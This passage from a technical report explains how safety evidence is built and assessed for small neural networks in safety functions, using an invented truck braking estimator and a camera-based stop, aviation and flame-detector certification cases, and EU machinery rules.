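*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) builds such an argument from three properties. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software, including AI, that existing standards cannot cover. *Intent* means that the specification describes what people need. *Correctness* means that the product meets the specification in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything else the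 product does causes no unacceptable harm.

### The stopping-distance argument

The argument below uses the same invented truck and assumes that every check has passed. The truck's network is the 3-50-50-1 version with 8-bit inputs and weights. The safety claim is that, within the operating domain, the truck starts braking early enough to stop before reaching any stationary obstacle its distance sensor detects.

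Intent depends on the reference distance D, which engineers derive from the mechanics of braking and compare with brake tests. For correctness, the developers run the finished code on the truck's processor for all 16.8 million input combinations and compare each estimate with D. They can also compare neighbouring estimates to show that the estimate never falls when an input rises. The same results support innocuity, because limits above and below D leave little room for unspecified behaviour.

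| Property | Evidence | Assumption left over |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiable | The formula for D, the five-part specification, and brake tests that agree with D | The brakes deliver 4.5 kilonewtons after 0.35 seconds, and the floor is clean |
| Deterministic | Frozen parameters and integer arithmetic | Nobody changes the parameters in service |
| Traceable | Each requirement leads to a check of the whole function, and a checksum identifies the version checked | The assessor accepts tracing to the function instead of to single weights |
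| Analysable | Comparison with D for every input | The comparison program is correct |
| Bounded in time and memory | 2,700 multiplications, 3,104 bytes of parameters, and a worst-case timing analysis | The timing model matches the processor |
| Testable | The exhaustive run, plus test stops with the complete truck | The test truck behaves like the others |
| Tolerant of faults | Checksum before each estimate, inputs with known answers, range checks, bit-flip tests | Sensor errors stay within their limits, and the brakes respond when the program rejects an estimate |

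The assessor should spend more time on the right-hand column than on the network. If worn brakes lose a tenth of their force, the truck needs 8.48 m to stop instead of 7.51 m when speed, load and slope are all at their limits. The extra 0.97 m is almost twice the error that the specification allows the network, and none of the 16.8 million comparisons would reveal it. The safety case therefore needs a schedule for testing the brakes. The developers could also calculate D with a lower braking force to allow for some wear.

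A mistake in the program that calculates D is just as serious if the developers use that program for both training and checking. If the program left out the slope, it would calculate D as 5.84 m at the same limits. The network could match this wrong value, pass every comparison and make the truck stop 1.7 m too late. To prevent this, a second engineer should write the comparison program from the specification, and the brake tests should include a fully loaded truck on the steepest slope.

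Physical tests can also expose delays. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops as an example of something hard to simulate. For the truck at full speed, each extra tenth of a second before the brakes act adds 0.4 m to the stopping distance.

### The same table for a camera

In another invented example, a camera watches the floor around a machine, and a neural network triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close.

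| Property | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiable | Labelled images and a description of the scenes they should cover | **No entry:** nobody can state the correct output for every image |
| Deterministic | Frozen parameters and a fixed order of arithmetic | Complete |
| Traceable | Requirements lead to groups of test images, such as people who are sitting or half hidden | **Statistical only** |
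| Analysable | Proofs that small changes to particular images do not change the answer | **No entry** for images in general |
| Bounded in time and memory | Fixed image size and a worst-case timing analysis | Complete |
| Testable | Encounters with people, sampled from real use | **Statistical only** |
| Tolerant of faults | Checksums and a stop when the camera fails | Complete for those faults, but **statistical only** for a person the network misses |

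The two rows that are complete without qualification describe how the computer runs the network, and they would be the same if the network had never learned to recognise a person. All the evidence about recognising people comes from samples, so the developers can claim only the failure rate that their number of independent trials supports.

The choice of performance measure also matters. Egawa and Mariani list acceptance criteria for single pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. If a distant person fills 0.5 per cent of an image, a network that misses the person completely can still label 99.5 per cent of the pixels correctly. For a protective stop, the relevant measure is whether the machine stopped in time in each encounter.

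The same contrast appears in the FAA's expectations. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which applicants will have to write requirements and supply evidence: precision, behaviour inside and outside the domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data. The truck's developers can work out nearly all of these exactly from the exhaustive run. The camera's developers have to rely on judgement even for completeness, because nobody can list every scene.

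### Attempts at approval in aviation

Progress has been slow in aviation. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft did not use AI components, even for entertainment. The cases below have reached different stages. Design assurance level (DAL) A is aviation's strictest level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

| Function | Network | Level | Evidence | Outcome |
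|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a cruising altitude | Compact network that replaces an algorithm | DAL D | Design, operating domain, training record and test results | Agreement with the FAA on how to show compliance |
| Detecting other aircraft by camera | Image network | DAL C | Development evidence, reviewed in audits | Two of four audits complete by June 2025 |
| Aligning an aircraft with the runway after touchdown | Image networks with three cameras | DAL A, assumed for research | Structured safety argument | Research report |
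| Detecting flames in industrial plants | Four to eight hidden units in a patent's example | SIL 3, low demand | Predicted hardware failure rates and an assessment of the software | Certificate since 2009 |

The altitude function is the Collins Aerospace network discussed earlier. The company's engineers worked with the FAA for more than a year, according to Evans, and the resulting issue paper covers several equipment standards. It records an agreed method but does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the usual assurance requirements were not relaxed for the network.

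Daedalean, a Swiss company, carried out two studies with EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The first developed *learning assurance*, the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in training and that the network performs well on new data. It also introduced a W-shaped process. The first half of the W covers data, training and checking the model, and the second covers turning it into working software and hardware. EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) adds an analysis of why graphics processors for such networks are hard to certify. Daedalean also worked with the FAA on landing guidance, which led to a 140-page report in 2022.

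These studies influenced later guidance, but they did not approve a product. According to Daedalean, the FAA issued an issue paper in April 2022 and EASA issued its equivalent, a certification review item. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported that the company was seeking DAL C for the aeroplane and helicopter versions of its traffic detector and expected certification by the end of that year. Destinus had completed its $225 million purchase of the company by January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International. After more than three years of formal work, the camera-based function was only halfway through its audits, although the regulators were closely involved from the start.

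The runway system is only a research case. Paul and colleagues had earlier applied their method to a DAL D function, and this time they assumed DAL A to test the method more severely. Nobody could currently use their argument to get approval in Europe, because EASA will not initially accept networks in components at levels A or B. The draft aviation standard also goes no higher than level C.

### A SIL 3 detector with a neural network inside

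The flame detector is the closest of these cases to an ordinary industrial safety function. MSA Safety's *FL4000 Brochure* (2024) shows four infrared sensors whose signals pass through conventional processing, a neural network classifier and further processing before they reach the alarm output. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) explains that the network is there to prevent false alarms from sources such as lightning, welding and hot objects. The network is part of the safety function because it can also suppress a true alarm.

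FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) rates the FL4000H model as suitable for use up to SIL 3 in low demand mode, and gives an average probability of failure on demand of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Its other figures show where this number comes from. Dangerous hardware faults that the detector's diagnostics miss occur at a rate of 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With a test every 90 days, such a fault lasts 1,080 hours on average. Dangerous faults that the diagnostics catch occur at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and repair takes four hours. The sum is

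1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,080 + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

The certified probability of failure, 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, includes only hardware faults. It leaves out fires that the network fails to recognise, so a buyer would be wrong to read it as the chance of missing a fire. If the network missed one fire in 1,000, the true probability of failure would be about 40 times higher, but the certificate would show the same number. This is normal practice and not an error by FM Approvals, because IEC 61508 does not assign a probability to systematic failures. The certificate does also cover Part 3 of the standard, which deals with software.

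A patent from the manufacturer describes such a network, though the one in the product may differ. In the patent's example (Shubinsky, Baliga and colleagues, 2014, *Patent 2573599 Summary*), the software breaks each sensor's signal into 512 frequency values and passes them to a network with four to eight hidden units. With four sensors, eight hidden units and three outputs, the network has 2,048 inputs and about 16,400 parameters. Although it has very few units, it has too many inputs for the exhaustive and grid-based checks that work for the truck.

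The inventors relied on tests instead. They trained the network on lighters, torches and pans of burning fuel, and on things that should not trigger an alarm, such as welding, reflected sunlight and waving hands. They also shook the detector and heated it to 85°C. They found that a network trained on three fuels could detect the others they tried. Each test produced 3,000 samples in 30 seconds, but these came from one scene, so they are far from 3,000 independent trials. To prevent a single stray reading from raising the alarm, the software can also require several high outputs within a set time, such as four in one second.

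A certifier can still reasonably judge such a device, because people know how to test a flame detector. MSA Safety's brochure lists approval under EN 54-10, the European standard for flame detectors, which uses test fires however the detector works internally. There is no equivalent set of tests for recognising every person in a warehouse.

A certified processor or software library provides evidence that a network's multiplications and additions are correct, but that evidence would be the same if the network's weights were random. A claim about what the network has learned needs an assessment that names the trained model, its version and its operating domain.

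### What EU law requires

A SIL certificate is not a legal approval. In the European Union, a machine with a learned safety component must meet the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* notes that this date stayed the same when the EU changed its AI rules in 2026.

Machinery makers had faced two overlapping laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Union changed this with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, along with duties on quality management, logs, monitoring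 after sale and reporting serious incidents. These additions are due to apply by 2 August 2028, so a truck that goes on sale in early 2027 must meet the Machinery Regulation before the detailed AI requirements exist.

The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery, as EUbusiness notes. In the text that the EU adopted in 2023, two of the six concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. It is unclear whether these categories include a network whose parameters are frozen before sale, since it evolves during training but not in service. The truck's manufacturer should settle this with a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out these assessments, before assuming that the categories exclude frozen networks.

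The Omnibus also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The truck's estimator qualifies by its purpose. A route planner that only saves battery power does not qualify by its purpose, and the introduction to the Omnibus excludes systems intended solely to optimise performance. But the planner could qualify under the second half of the definition if a bad route could injure somebody. A limiter that makes every route harmless would strengthen the manufacturer's case that the planner is not a safety component.

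Assessors and regulators are still preparing for AI. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an AI laboratory run by the German TÜV inspection companies was developing quality criteria and test methods. In aviation, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and was still preparing its responses to comments in September 2026. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

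### What a change invalidates

Evidence applies to one version of a network in one set of conditions. If either changes, the kind of evidence determines how much of it remains valid.

| Change | Work for the truck | Work for the camera-based stop |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All 16.8 million comparisons and the bit-flip tests | The complete statistical test, with new test data |
| New sensor | Measuring its errors, and repeating the comparisons if the scaling or rounding changes | Usually new training images, then the complete statistical test |
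| New site | Checking that its slopes, loads and floor are within the domain | A statistical test in the new conditions |
| New processor or compiler | The comparisons and the timing analysis | The timing analysis, and a comparison with the old outputs on stored images |
| New brakes | Brake tests and a new D, then the comparisons | Recalculating how early the network must detect a person |

Retraining the truck's network invalidates every result about its parameters, but the comparisons take 75 minutes to repeat. The brake tests remain valid because retraining doesn't change the physics. If the truck gets stronger brakes, the old estimates are still long enough to be safe, although some may exceed the upper limit. For a small network, proofs from a verification tool are almost as easy to repeat as the comparisons, since the tool runs in minutes and needs no new data.

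Retraining the camera's network discards the evidence that takes the most effort to produce. Even training again on the same data can produce a different network. Shubinsky and colleagues found that the order of the tests affected what their flame detector learned. A new site can also invalidate the statistical test results, even if the network is unchanged, because the test represented the old site.

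The truck's program can check whether some site conditions are within the operating domain. A ramp with a 7 per cent slope is outside it, so the truck would brake whenever it reached one. That is safe, but to let the truck use the ramp, the developers would have to extend the domain, retrain the network and repeat the comparisons. An oily floor is more dangerous, because no sensor detects it.

Under EASA's guidance, developers who change the computing platform or development environment must analyze the impact to determine which evidence to produce again. Retraining is less settled. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, posed the research question of how much retraining a new sensor or network structure requires. In its 2023 advice to the FAA, an industry committee asked for procedures for updating networks in certified systems. Evans reports that two years later, an engineer at the aircraft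 maker Joby Aviation still called safe updating "the next big question".

Small networks are easier to reassess after retraining. The truck's developers could agree with the assessor in advance that a retrained version is acceptable if it keeps the same structure and operating domain and passes every comparison again. The assessor would then approve the procedure once and review the results for each version. An equivalent agreement for the camera would require the developers to run a full statistical test on each version.

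Any such agreement also needs to control who can change the parameters. In the flame detector patent, users can update the network over a data link. General Monitors' manual describes the product's data links as separate from the safety function and unable to interfere with it. That description would be hard to defend for any detector that accepted new weights over a data link, because the new weights could change which fires it recognises.

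### Signs that a claim is not ready

An assessor can often find the weak points before studying the network in detail:

- The developers report an accuracy, such as 97 per cent, but no limit on any single error. The helicopter weight estimator's average error had this weakness.
- A proof or test concerns a different version. The checksums may not match, or the developers may have verified the floating-point model while the machine runs 8-bit code.
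- The case relies on a certificate for the processor, the library or the hardware failure rate as evidence for what the network has learned.
- The same program supplies the correct answers for training and for checking, and nobody has compared it with the real machine.
- The developers chose the final network by its score on the test set, or retrained it on cases that it had failed.
- The operating domain includes a condition, such as a clean floor, that no sensor measures and no named person maintains.
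- The monitor's detection rate comes from artificial errors instead of errors that this network makes.
- A proof is valid only because no input satisfies its conditions.
- The documents do not explain what happens after retraining.

Developers can correct most of these faults with more work. But the first may be impossible to correct for a camera-based stop, because setting a limit on each error requires a definition of the correct output.
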